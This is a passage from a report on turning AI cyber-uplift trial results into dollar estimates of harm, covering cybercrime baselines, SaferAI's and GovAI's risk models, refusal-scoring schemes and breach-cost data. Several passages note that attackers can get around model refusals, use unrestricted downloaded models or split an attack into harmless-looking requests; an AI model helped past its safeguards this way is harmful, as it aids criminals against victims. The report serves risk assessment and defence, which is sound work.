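| Businesses' direct losses and response costs | $726 per UK business × 3 for incidents other than the worst × 1.4 million businesses × 1.8 to include the public sector × 32 to scale to the world economy | $200 billion |
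| Spending on defence | $200 billion of security spending × 0.5 | $100 billion |

Several of these multipliers are guesses, as Lukosiute and colleagues acknowledge. The UK survey covered only the cost of each business's worst incident, so the factor of 3 is a judgement about all its other incidents. The half in the last row is also an assumption, meant to avoid double-counting response costs from the row above.

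The individuals' row also contains an inconsistency. The calculation assumes that the survey covered 30 per cent of cybercrime against individuals, the share in 2019, but the same report gives 14 per cent for 2024. Using 14 per cent would raise individuals' losses to about $444 billion and the total to about $740 billion. The $444 billion figure is close to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's estimate, cited in UNICRI's *Tracking the unseen* (2026), that scammers stole more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that $500 billion could be too low.

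Victims reported far smaller losses to the FBI, $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The global estimate is 24 times the 2025 figure, mainly because the FBI hears mostly from Americans, records mostly direct losses and misses many unreported crimes. Scaling the 2024 figure up to the world economy gives about $630 billion if victims report a tenth of losses and $70 billion if they report nine-tenths. Anterola, Ball and colleagues sensibly treat the FBI's total as a lower bound in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

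The reported total rose by 26 per cent in 2025, but this is weak evidence that AI increased harm. A rise in the reporting rate from 10 to 12.6 per cent would have produced the same increase with no extra crime. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to reveal a gradual increase caused by AI. Their wide interval also makes any conversion imprecise, so a 5 per cent rise in harm could be worth anything from $5 billion to $50 billion a year.

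The baseline should also match the crime that a trial tested. Fraud made up 85 per cent of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, but participants in the RAND and Shenzhen trials broke into computer systems. Multiplying their uplift by the whole $500 billion would assume that AI helps romance scammers as much as it helps intruders. The business part of the estimate is a closer match, but it leaves out some of the harm from intrusions because criminals use stolen personal data to defraud individuals.

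### Why defence spending should be separate

Organisations spend $100 billion of the $500 billion baseline on protecting themselves. If AI let them buy the same protection for 30 per cent less, the baseline would fall by $30 billion, although the same attacks would still succeed. A tool that prevented 5 per cent of the other $400 billion would reduce the baseline by only $20 billion, so it would look less useful than the cheaper protection.

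Including defence spending also distorts estimates of the harm attackers cause. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20 per cent increase in cybercrime damage would add $100 billion a year, enough to reach a threshold that some AI companies have used for catastrophic harm. This assumes that defence spending and losses both rise by 20 per cent. If defence spending stayed the same, a 20 per cent rise in losses would add $80 billion, and losses would have to rise by 25 per cent to reach the threshold.

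An evaluator can easily count the same saving twice. If AI saves time for a security company's analysts and the company lowers its fees, the evaluator might count both the value of the saved hours and the fall in customers' defence spending.

Cheaper defence is still a benefit, and a study of cybercrime's total cost to society should include it. An estimate of net risk should list it separately, which leaves a baseline of about $400 billion. Response costs, such as repairing systems after a breach, should stay in that baseline because they arise from attacks, so a tool that makes the clean-up cheaper reduces the average loss per successful attack.

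### Average losses and rare disasters

Everyday crime costs more than even very large single attacks. WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, cost at most about $10 billion, or 2 per cent of the estimated annual total. A 1 per cent annual chance of a $100 billion catastrophe adds $1 billion to expected annual loss, the same as a 0.25 per cent rise in the $400 billion of ordinary losses.

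Policymakers still have reasons to treat the catastrophe differently. Banks and insurers can absorb many small frauds spread over a year, but a single attack that disables hospitals, payments and electricity together could overwhelm the people who would normally repair the damage. SB 53 partly reflects this concern, since its limit applies to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues therefore use the $500 billion only as a rough guide to scale in their estimate of $67.9 billion in AI-enabled harm, and warn that it does not measure the same thing as the legal limit.

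The alternative is to estimate the probability of a loss above a set size. Murray and colleagues designed their method to produce such estimates, for example the chance that annual cyber damage will exceed a given dollar amount. For catastrophes, the threshold would apply to a single event instead of a year's total. This probability can move in the opposite direction to expected loss. If defenders' tools cut ordinary losses by 2 per cent, they save $8 billion a year. If the same model raises the annual chance of a $100 billion attack from 1 to 3 per cent, it adds $2 billion to expected annual loss. Expected loss falls by $6 billion overall, while the chance of a catastrophe triples.

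With this unit, the probability is hard to estimate because there are few or no past events to base it on. In a July 2026 report listed in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, Matthew van der Merwe considers a cyberattack that cuts power to about 100 million Americans for roughly a week, which would be about ten thousand times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a power grid so far. A threshold also excludes all harm below it, and Lukosiute and colleagues warn that focusing on single catastrophes could miss a large rise in ordinary crime.

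### Scoring without a unit

Some decisions, such as which kinds of security request a model should refuse, have to be made before anyone can estimate dollars or probabilities. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes ordinal scores, which rank requests without measuring how far apart they are. Experts rate the technical content of a request and ignore its stated purpose. They judge how much of an attack it would complete, how harmful that attack could be and how much expertise it involves.

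Two further ratings cover the value to defenders. Defensive benefit has four levels, from "negligible" to "essential". A request to fix one narrow weakness rates as moderate, while a request to configure an organisation's firewalls, monitoring and device protection rates as essential. Expected frequency has five levels and describes how often legitimate users would make such a request. Running an antivirus scan is "extremely common", whereas installing a certificate to inspect encrypted traffic is "quite uncommon". The developer then uses the ratings to set a rule for which requests the model answers. In the strictest example, the model answers only if the offensive risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate.

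The scheme shows the downside of a refusal without requiring an estimate of global cybercrime. But it cannot produce a net risk, because nobody can subtract "significant" benefit from "medium" risk. The two sides also differ in scope, since Linder and colleagues assess the offensive side for a single response but want the defensive value to reflect all users and requests. Answering a common request with a modest benefit might therefore prevent more total harm than answering a rare one rated essential, but nobody can tell from the labels how much more.

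The ratings also depend on who gives them. Linder and colleagues found that experts judged frequency from their own experience, and they recommend using data instead. The scheme also rates each request in isolation, so an attacker could split an attack into requests that each look harmless.

### Match the unit to the decision

The best unit is the one whose value would change the decision, as long as both attacker and defender results can be converted into it. A team choosing which flaws to patch first can count the exploitations it expects to prevent, and a manager planning staff rotas can use hours. A hospital comparing two security products should use its own expected annual loss and list any risk to patients separately. Ordinal scores are enough for rules on individual requests.

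A developer deciding whether to release a model widely needs to estimate the expected annual loss, excluding defence spending, because the model could affect millions of ordinary crimes as well as the work of defenders. The developer should also estimate the probability of a catastrophe above a stated size, and set a limit on that probability before seeing the results. Otherwise, a large enough saving on everyday fraud could justify almost any increase in the probability of catastrophe.

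## Turn attacker success rates into expected harm

The completion rate in an attack trial is an estimate of the chance that an attempt succeeds. To convert it into harm, an evaluator also needs to know how many people attack, how often each of them tries and how much a successful attack costs. Multiplying the four numbers gives expected annual loss:

*Expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × average loss per success*

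Risk managers in many industries use this kind of calculation. Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI start with how often attacks begin, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. They split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could change either.

In an invented example, 1,000 criminals each make 20 attempts a year to break into small companies. About 3.1 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. That makes 20,000 attempts and 625 successful attacks, so the expected annual loss is about $31 million.

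### Success across an attack chain

The 3.1 per cent in the example comes from an attack with five steps, where the criminals complete each step half the time. One failure ends the attack, so the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵. If AI raises the success rate of one step to 70 per cent, the chance of completing the attack rises to 4.4 per cent. Successful attacks then increase from 625 to 875 a year, and harm enabled is $12.5 million.

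The chain's success rate rises in proportion to the success rate of each step, so if attackers already complete a step half the time, AI help with that step alone can at most double the chain's rate. But if AI raised the success rate of all five steps from 50 to 70 per cent, the chain's rate would rise more than fivefold, to 16.8 per cent. A trial of a single step can therefore miss most of AI's effect.

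The multiplication is valid only if each probability describes attackers who have already completed the earlier steps. Suppose attackers complete each step 90 per cent of the time against the half of companies with weak security, and 10 per cent of the time against the half with strong security. Five separate trials, one for each step and each on a random mix of companies, would find a 50 per cent success rate at every step, which multiplies to 3.1 per cent. But attackers would complete the whole chain at 59 per cent of the weak companies and almost none of the strong ones, or about 30 per cent overall, which is more than nine times the product. Trials that follow the same people through a whole chain, as RAND's did, avoid this error.

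### What a trial leaves out

A trial's organisers set the number of participants and the time they have, and nobody loses any money, so the result can only help estimate the probability of success. Outside the trial, AI could also bring in new attackers, let existing ones try more often or help them target richer victims. The table extends the example to a case in which AI improves one step, increases the number of attackers by 50% and lets each make 20% more attempts.

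| Factor | No AI | AI improves one step | AI also adds attackers and attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Probability of success | 3.1% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Average loss per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected annual loss | $31 million | $44 million | $79 million |

Researchers would get the same trial result in both cases with AI, but the harm enabled is $12.5 million in one and $47.5 million in the other.

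The Shenzhen trial can illustrate the conversion. The success rate at reaching internal networks rose from 15 per cent without AI to 65 per cent with it, a factor of 4.3. Suppose that, without AI, intrusions of this kind cost an industry $100 million a year. If real attackers improved by the same factor and nothing else changed, the annual loss would rise to $433 million, and harm enabled would be $333 million. The confidence interval for the rise, 24 to 76 percentage points, puts harm enabled between $160 million and $507 million if the 15 per cent is right. But the 15 per cent is also uncertain, so the true range is wider, even before correcting for differences between the trial and real attacks.

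### SaferAI's nine models

Because no trial covers every factor, SaferAI relied on experts' judgement to estimate how AI would change them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the organisation's method to nine kinds of attack. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The researchers favoured combinations that were common, realistic and likely to become more harmful with AI.
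2. Break each scenario down into the four factors of expected loss, and break the probability of success down into the steps of the attack. They kept only steps whose failure would end the attack.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers have no useful AI. The data came from governments, security companies and the press, and a specialist reviewed each scenario.
4. Choose a test of AI ability that bears on each factor. They used two benchmarks: Cybench, which consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws.
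5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given benchmark task and all the easier ones.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of possible losses instead of a single number.

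For the fifth step, the researchers used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. In each round, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, led the discussion between the two rounds.

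The process is slow. One scenario, ransomware against small companies, required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so the researchers used human experts only for that scenario. For the others, they simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional personas. The simulated experts answered in one round, because a second round had not improved their estimates in early tests. One human expert then checked their figures for implausible values.

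| Attackers | Attack | Expected loss with the best AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Fraud through deceptive emails | Higher (the largest rise) |
| Individual professionals | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| Individual professionals | Stealing passwords for sale | Higher |
| Criminal groups | Overloading a service to take it offline | Higher |
| Criminal groups | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
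| Criminal groups | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| States such as North Korea | Disrupting a small infrastructure site | Higher |
| States such as North Korea | Disrupting a large infrastructure site | Higher |
| The most capable states | Espionage | Lower |

Expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further when Murray and colleagues assumed an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

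The two decreases are probably not good evidence that AI makes those attacks less harmful. The simulated experts did argue that current tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the decrease comes from how they expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues found that they often narrowed the ranges of the baseline estimates. For example, if a factor is probably $1 million but could be as high as $20 million, its average is well above $1 million. Replacing that estimate with "$1.2 million, give or take $200,000" raises the best guess but lowers the average. Narrower ranges would also lower the results in the other scenarios, so some of the seven increases may be too small.

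In some scenarios AI mainly raised the probability of success, and in others it mainly raised the number of attackers or the damage per attack. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor to the increases. The simulated experts' explanation was that the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would keep attackers from making many more attempts. If that is right, an evaluator should not assume that attackers who work twice as fast will attack twice as often.

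Murray and colleagues also separate "efficacy uplift", the factor by which AI multiplies the probability of success, from "volume uplift", the factor by which it multiplies the number of attacks. A trial can measure only efficacy uplift. The email fraud scenario had one of the largest volume uplifts of the nine, so even a perfect trial of individual fraudsters would miss much of the harm.

### Where the experts disagreed

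The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI system became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, whereas an estimate of the number of attackers has no upper limit. The disagreement is still a serious problem for the conversion, because trials provide no evidence about these quantities.

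The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human experts' by less than 6 per cent on average and never by more than 15 per cent, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70 per cent lower. Such differences compound when the factors are multiplied, so if two estimates are each 70 per cent lower, their product is 91 per cent lower, or about one-eleventh as large. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total loss was at times more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

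Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested simulated panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between their estimates and the actual results, which is encouraging for questions about what AI systems can do. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a constant error, because estimates that are all ten times too low can still correlate perfectly with the truth. Benchmark results also resemble the probabilities, on which the simulated and human experts already agreed. They don't check estimates of how many criminals there are or how much damage each attack does.

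The human estimates also have problems. One expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of its baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's should usually give wider ranges, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. The average increase in loss was higher than the middle half of the simulated outcomes, so a few very high estimates had a large influence on the result. With nine experts, replacing one or two could change the result substantially.

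Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The method is more useful for identifying which factors matter and where more evidence would help. Even that use is limited, because neither benchmark tests an AI system's ability to deceive people. The simulated experts had to infer that ability from hacking tasks when estimating email fraud, which showed the largest increase.

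The models also hold defences fixed. Murray and colleagues left out defenders' use of AI because they expect attackers to adopt it faster, though they say later versions could include it. Defenders' use of AI still prevents some harm even if they adopt it more slowly, so the results are estimates of harm enabled, not net risk. Adding up the nine scenarios would not give total harm enabled, because the researchers kept each one narrow to make it easier to estimate.

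They also assume that attackers can use all of the AI system's abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by using a modified model that anyone can download. To relax this assumption, they suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. The factor should apply only to the increase in loss, because attackers without access still cause the baseline loss. If full access would raise a scenario's loss from $100 million to $300 million, and half the attackers have it, the expected loss is roughly $200 million. Multiplying the whole $300 million by one half would give $150 million, which is too low.

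### GovAI's estimate for computer worms

A narrower model from GovAI starts with something closer to a trial result. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied malicious software that spreads between computers by itself and wipes, encrypts or corrupts their data. They estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively.

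They think the main obstacle to building a comparable worm today is obtaining what they call an elite exploit, a way to break into widely used software that needs no action by the victim and gives the attacker extensive control. There is some historical support for this. Before 2005, individual hackers often released worms that reached large numbers of computers, which suggests that many people were willing to do so. Such attacks became rare as security improved. Then in April 2017 someone leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and within about two months other attackers had used them in both WannaCry and NotPetya.

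Halstead and Righetti asked what would happen if a study at the end of 2025 found that AI let 25 per cent of moderately skilled hackers build an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They assumed that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. Their report tries to convert the completion rate from this hypothetical uplift trial into dollars.

Their model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they estimate the chance that its members could launch a worm in a given year and the chance that at least one of them would be willing to. The product of the two is *p*, the chance that the class attacks. The chance that at least one class attacks is then

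*1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)*

and multiplying this by the damage from a worm gives the expected damage. Simply adding the five chances would double-count the years in which more than one class attacks.

Suppose that without AI only two classes of attacker pose a threat, with a 10 and a 5 per cent chance of attacking in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is then 14.5 per cent. If AI gives a third class a 20 per cent chance, the total rises to 31.6 per cent. At $20 billion of damage per worm, expected damage rises from $2.9 billion to $6.3 billion a year, so the harm enabled by AI is $3.4 billion a year. These figures are invented, but Halstead and Righetti use the same calculation.

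They count only the first major worm because it could prompt defenders to improve security or inspire imitators, either of which would change the damage from later worms. They also regret not having a separate term for the number of attackers in each class. The chance that someone is willing to attack depends on how many people are able to, so respondents had to account for both in one number.

Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to get a wider range of views. The first round had 21 respondents, including eight experts, and the second had 17, including four experts. Respondents estimated the chances of attack, while Halstead and Righetti supplied the damage figures for a worm, which ranged from $1 billion to $150 billion. With the hypothetical AI capability, expected damage from the first major worm rose by between roughly $1 billion and $10 billion a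 year, with wide uncertainty. This would add 0.25 to 2.5 per cent to annual cybercrime losses, which are $400 billion excluding defence spending.

Respondents also gave the probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. The median expert put this at 41 per cent with the AI capability, 3.5 times the baseline without it, which was therefore about 12 per cent. The median superforecaster's probability tripled to 15 per cent. Halstead and Righetti calculate expected damage of about $2.4 billion a year from the experts' baseline probability and $1 billion from the superforecasters'. If the damage per worm stayed the same, the higher probabilities would add about $6 billion and $2 billion a year respectively, both within the model's range.

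The agreement is reassuring, but the estimates are less independent than they look because the same small group supplied much of the input to both. Everyone had also read a 16-page briefing based on an earlier version of the report. The briefing left out Halstead and Righetti's own probabilities, but it may still have encouraged respondents to see elite exploits as the main obstacle. Some of the experts had commented on drafts, and the researchers had recruited experts partly because they were easy to reach. Respondents also gave similar totals while holding quite different views about which attackers would cause the extra damage.

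### Early access for defenders

The model assumes that defenders get no benefit from the new capability, so the $1 billion to $10 billion figure covers only the harm enabled. Halstead and Righetti considered defence separately by asking how different ways of releasing the AI model would change the risk. In one option, the developer keeps control of the model and trains it to refuse dangerous requests. In another, four large software companies and three vetted organisations of security testers get unrestricted access for four months, and then anyone can download the model.

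The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that either option would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release. Respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months would be long enough, because defenders have so much software to protect and might need to fix so many flaws. Some argued that the eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit, since attackers could then use the model indefinitely. Respondents expected refusals to hinder mainly less skilled attackers, because capable groups could get around the refusals or steal the model.

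These answers support giving defenders a head start, but the survey had too few respondents, with views too different, to give a reliable percentage reduction in risk. The question also covered only worms that cause at least $10 billion in damage, whereas defenders with early access would fix flaws that attackers could use in many other ways.

### How newer models overtook the forecasts

The survey asked when AI would reach the hypothetical capability. Halstead and Righetti's summary gives the median expert's answer as 2031 and the median superforecaster's as 2029, while the body of their report gives 2032 and 2030. Both pairs of dates now look too late. In April 2026, a few months after the survey closed, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which turned a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times. An earlier Anthropic model had done so twice in several hundred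 attempts.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos passed 68.6 per cent of expert-level tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released weeks later, passed 71.4 per cent. This progress makes SaferAI's results dated, because they treat the best systems of late 2025 as the state of the art.

According to Halstead and Righetti, none of the exploits that Anthropic reported met every part of their definition, and the exploits came from expert teams with large budgets rather than moderately skilled hackers. Anthropic had also not released a version of Mythos without safeguards. But Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would meet their condition.

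Respondents estimated the damage on the assumption that AI already had the capability, so the error in the forecasts does not invalidate the damage estimate, but it does make that assumption more likely to hold. A developer would multiply the estimate by the chance that its own release makes the assumption true. At a 10 per cent chance, the expected increase is $100 million to $1 billion a year, and at 50 per cent it is $500 million to $5 billion.

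### Should experts estimate the total directly?

A simpler alternative to multiplying estimates is to describe an AI system to experts and ask how much damage it will do. Supporters of this approach argue that a formula can leave out the most important factors. If attacks become more profitable, more people will attack. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. Defenders may use the same AI system to fix their software. Experts can account for these responses when they estimate total damage, but not when they estimate the chance that an attacker completes one step.

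They also distrust the agreement that experts reach on narrow questions. If experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and a formula chosen by the researchers hides that disagreement. Experts who have seen a detailed description of an AI system also know more about it than they could learn from two benchmark scores.

Jakub Krys, one of the SaferAI researchers, replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. When a question is broad, each expert imagines a different scenario, so their answers may differ even when they agree. He cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question down improved the estimates. Unlike a single total, a model with separate parts also shows where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide what to fix. But he accepted that relying on two benchmarks was probably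 the main limitation of SaferAI's approach. He was also unsure whether narrower questions still improve the estimate once researchers combine the answers. He would like to collect direct estimates of the total as well and use them to correct the model.

The worm survey allows a limited comparison because it asked about total damage directly as well as about its parts. The median expert's direct estimate of the total damage from all data-damaging worms in 2026 was about $15 billion without the new capability (the baseline) and $67 billion with it. The median superforecaster's estimates were $10 billion and $33 billion. Historical damage has averaged about $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti found the baseline estimates implausible, because the largest worms cause most of the damage and smaller ones could not plausibly make up the difference.

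Extreme outcomes may explain part of the gap. Respondents assigned probabilities to different ranges of damage, and the median expert gave a 0.095 per cent chance to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That answer alone adds between $1 billion and $9.5 billion to expected damage. Few people can reliably distinguish a one in a thousand chance from one in ten thousand, but here the difference changes expected damage by billions of dollars a year. The direct question about the probability of a $10 billion worm did not have this problem, and its answers were consistent with the historical record.

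Both kinds of estimate gave similar proportional increases. Expected total damage rose by a factor of 4.5 for the median expert and 3.3 for the median superforecaster, while the probability of a $10 billion worm rose by factors of 3.5 and 3. It therefore seems safer to take the baseline from recorded losses and ask experts only how many times larger it would become. Multiplying a baseline of $1 billion a year by three to five adds $2 billion to $4 billion a year. Good experts are still needed, because the tenfold gap between SaferAI's human and simulated panels was also in the proportional increase.

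A practical advantage of direct questions is that researchers can put them to more people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey in which 68 experts and forecasters, about three times as many as in GovAI's larger round, estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic.

But a direct estimate may not measure the same thing as a model. SaferAI's and GovAI's models hold defences fixed, so they estimate harm enabled. Some of GovAI's respondents mentioned that AI would help both sides. If they allowed for this in their totals, those totals are closer to net risk, and subtracting harm averted from them would count the defenders' gains twice. Experts who are asked for a total should therefore be told whether to assume that defenders have AI too.

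## Turn defenders' saved time into harm averted

The quickest way to put a dollar value on saved time is to multiply it by a wage. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), which proposes a cost model for comparing security tools, suggests $70 an hour for an analyst, including benefits and overheads. It assumes that a junior analyst spends 10 minutes on each alert and passes half of them to a senior colleague, who spends two hours on each. On those figures, the average alert costs about $80.

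At the same wage, adopters in the live-operations study of Security Copilot saved about 17 minutes, or $20, per incident. The adopters in Bono and colleagues' data averaged roughly 1,200 incidents a year, so each would save about $24,000 a year. Bono and colleagues cite an industry estimate that analysts' work on incidents costs $3.3 billion a year in the United States, and 30 per cent of that is about $1 billion.

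These figures measure labour cost. An analyst's hour costs the same whether it is spent on a false alarm or a real intruder, so the calculation would produce the same result for an organisation that nobody ever attacked. The saving therefore counts as a reduction in defence spending, not as harm averted.

Saved minutes reduce harm only if they add up to time that the team can use and the team spends that time on security work. That work must then catch more intrusions or contain them sooner, and doing so must prevent a loss.

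*Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) gives a formula for the last step. For each kind of incident, it multiplies three numbers and then adds up the results:

*Harm averted = incidents per year × cost per incident × fraction of that loss prevented*

An organisation may be able to estimate the first two from its own records or its insurer's. The third is harder to estimate, and the trials that measured time savings did not measure it.

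### Investigating alerts that the team used to skip

Suppose a team receives 1,000 alerts a day and has time to investigate 600. If AI cuts the time per alert by 30 per cent, the same staff can investigate 600 ÷ 0.7, or 857. The value of investigating the extra 257 depends on how many of the 400 alerts the team used to skip came from real intrusions.

In the table, ten real intrusions a year trigger an alert, and investigating one of them prevents a $200,000 loss. Each alert takes 10 minutes to investigate without AI, and the tool saves the team 30 hours a day.

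| How well the team chose its 600 alerts | Intrusions skipped per year without AI | Extra intrusions caught with AI | Harm averted per year | Saved time at $70 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 4 | 2.6 | $514,000 | $767,000 |
| Well | 1 | 0.6 | $129,000 | $767,000 |
| Perfectly | 0 | 0 | $0 | $767,000 |

The wage value is the same in every row, but harm averted ranges from half a million dollars to nothing. The wage value can also greatly understate harm averted. If each intrusion cost $5 million, harm averted in the first row would be almost $13 million.

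The example assumes that analysts recognise every intrusion they investigate. If they miss one in five, harm averted falls by a fifth.

Most teams try to investigate the most serious alerts first, so the skipped ones should contain fewer intrusions than a random selection. But serious attacks can begin with minor alerts. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks by low-impact means, such as malicious advertisements, and then hand over their access to a ransomware group. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that 30 per cent of ransomware attacks in 2025 began with an earlier break-in of this kind, up from 15 per cent in 2024. Mandiant therefore advises teams to treat routine malware alerts as high priority. Its evidence comes from organisations that called for help, so it cannot show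 how many similar alerts led to nothing.

A team could find out what it is missing by checking, after each known intrusion, whether it had skipped an earlier alert. This is more practical than investigating a random sample of skipped alerts. In the first row of the table, only about one skipped alert in 36,500 is a real intrusion, so a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none.

### Getting to each alert sooner

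A team that already investigates every alert can use the saved time to respond faster. In the simplest model of a queue, alerts arrive at random, the team handles them in order, and some take much longer than others. The average time from an alert's arrival to the end of the investigation is then

*Mean time = 1 ÷ (alerts the team can handle per hour − alerts that arrive per hour)*

A team that can handle 10 alerts an hour could handle 14.3 if each took 30 per cent less time.

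| Alerts arriving per hour | Mean time without AI | Mean time with AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.6 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 38% |
| 9 | 60 minutes | 11 minutes | 81% |
| 12 | No stable average, because the backlog keeps growing | 26 minutes | – |

The time spent working on each alert falls from 6 minutes to 4.2. The rest of the gain comes from shorter waits, which is why the team with 9 alerts an hour saves 15 times as many minutes per alert as the team with 3. The same trial result can therefore lead to very different improvements in response time.

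Bono and colleagues' 30 per cent reduction excludes the time an incident waits before an analyst opens it, so the full reduction could be larger at a busy organisation. But it includes any later pauses while the analyst does something else, and if part of the reduction came from shorter pauses, analysts' capacity would rise by less than these examples assume.

### Response elasticity

The next step is to estimate how much a faster response reduces the loss. Response elasticity is the percentage by which loss falls when response time falls by one per cent. For larger changes, the calculation is

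*New loss = old loss × (new response time ÷ old response time)^elasticity*

With an elasticity of 0.3, a 30 per cent cut in response time reduces the loss by 10 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same cut reduces the loss by 16 per cent, and with an elasticity of zero, the loss doesn't change.

The elasticity and the time saving have to refer to the same period. Suppose an organisation expects to lose $1 million a year to intrusions that last 14 days each, and the elasticity is 0.3 for the whole 14 days. Analysts spend the last hour of each intrusion dealing with it, and AI cuts that hour by 30 per cent. Putting 30 per cent into the formula would give $101,000 of harm averted. But the whole intrusion is only 18 minutes shorter, so the correct figure is about $270. To avert more, the team would have to use its freed time to find intruders earlier.

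### What the breach data show

The most widely quoted evidence comes from an annual study by the Ponemon Institute. IBM, which sells security products and services, sponsors the study and analyses the results. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. The 602 organisations in the study took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, or 247 days in total, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives an average cost of $5.65 million for breaches that lasted more than 200 days and $4.32 million, or 24 per cent less, for shorter ones.

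To turn this difference into an elasticity, we need the average length of the breaches in each group. The overall average cost implies that about half of the breaches fell into each group, so the two average lengths should add up to about 494 days. The elasticity is about 0.2 if the shorter breaches averaged 100 days, about 0.3 if they averaged 150 days, and nearly 0.5 if they averaged 180 days, which is close to the limit.

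IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) uses a simpler conversion, an average breach cost of $1,100 an hour. This is the total cost divided by the length of the breach, so it is a poor estimate of the cost of one more hour. Lawyers, notifications and lost customers cost money even if the organisation finds the breach at once. If the shorter breaches averaged between 100 and 150 days, each extra hour is associated with only $190 to $290 of extra cost.

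The cost difference between short and long breaches was similar in earlier years. In 2022 it was 23 per cent, based on IBM figures quoted in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023). But that paper and *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (2022) both rely on IBM for the link between time and cost, so neither independently confirms it.

The 2019 cost model goes further and fits a curve to IBM's 2018 averages. In millions of dollars, a breach that ends after *t* days costs

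*4.25 × exp(−12,007 ÷ t²)*

At 247 days, the curve's elasticity is about 0.4, which is within the range calculated from the 2026 data. At 30 days, however, the curve gives a total cost of $7, less than the model's price for ten minutes of an analyst's time. An evaluator therefore should not use the curve to value early detection.

### Do slow responses cause larger losses?

Several writers attribute the difference in IBM's data to speed. Stolfo (2019) wrote in *Cost of a Data Breach* that detecting a breach within 30 days saves an organisation $1 million. Stolfo, a computer scientist, also co-founded a company that sells detection technology. SecureWorld wrote that the breaches in the 2026 figures were of the same kind and that the difference was "almost entirely" one of speed.

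IBM's comparison does not support this, because the short and long breaches may differ in other ways. Skilled intruders are harder to find and may also steal more valuable data, so long breaches could cost more even if speed made no difference. In Mandiant's cases, the length of an intrusion depended heavily on the attacker. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, but for 122 days in cases of espionage and of North Koreans who had got jobs as IT workers. The overall median was up from 11 days a year earlier, which Mandiant (2026) attributes largely to intruders who hide in equipment that security tools often do not monitor.

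The bias could also run the other way. Ransomware gangs announce themselves once they have locked a victim's files, so their attacks can be short and very expensive. If the data include many such attacks, the difference between the two averages understates the true effect of speed.

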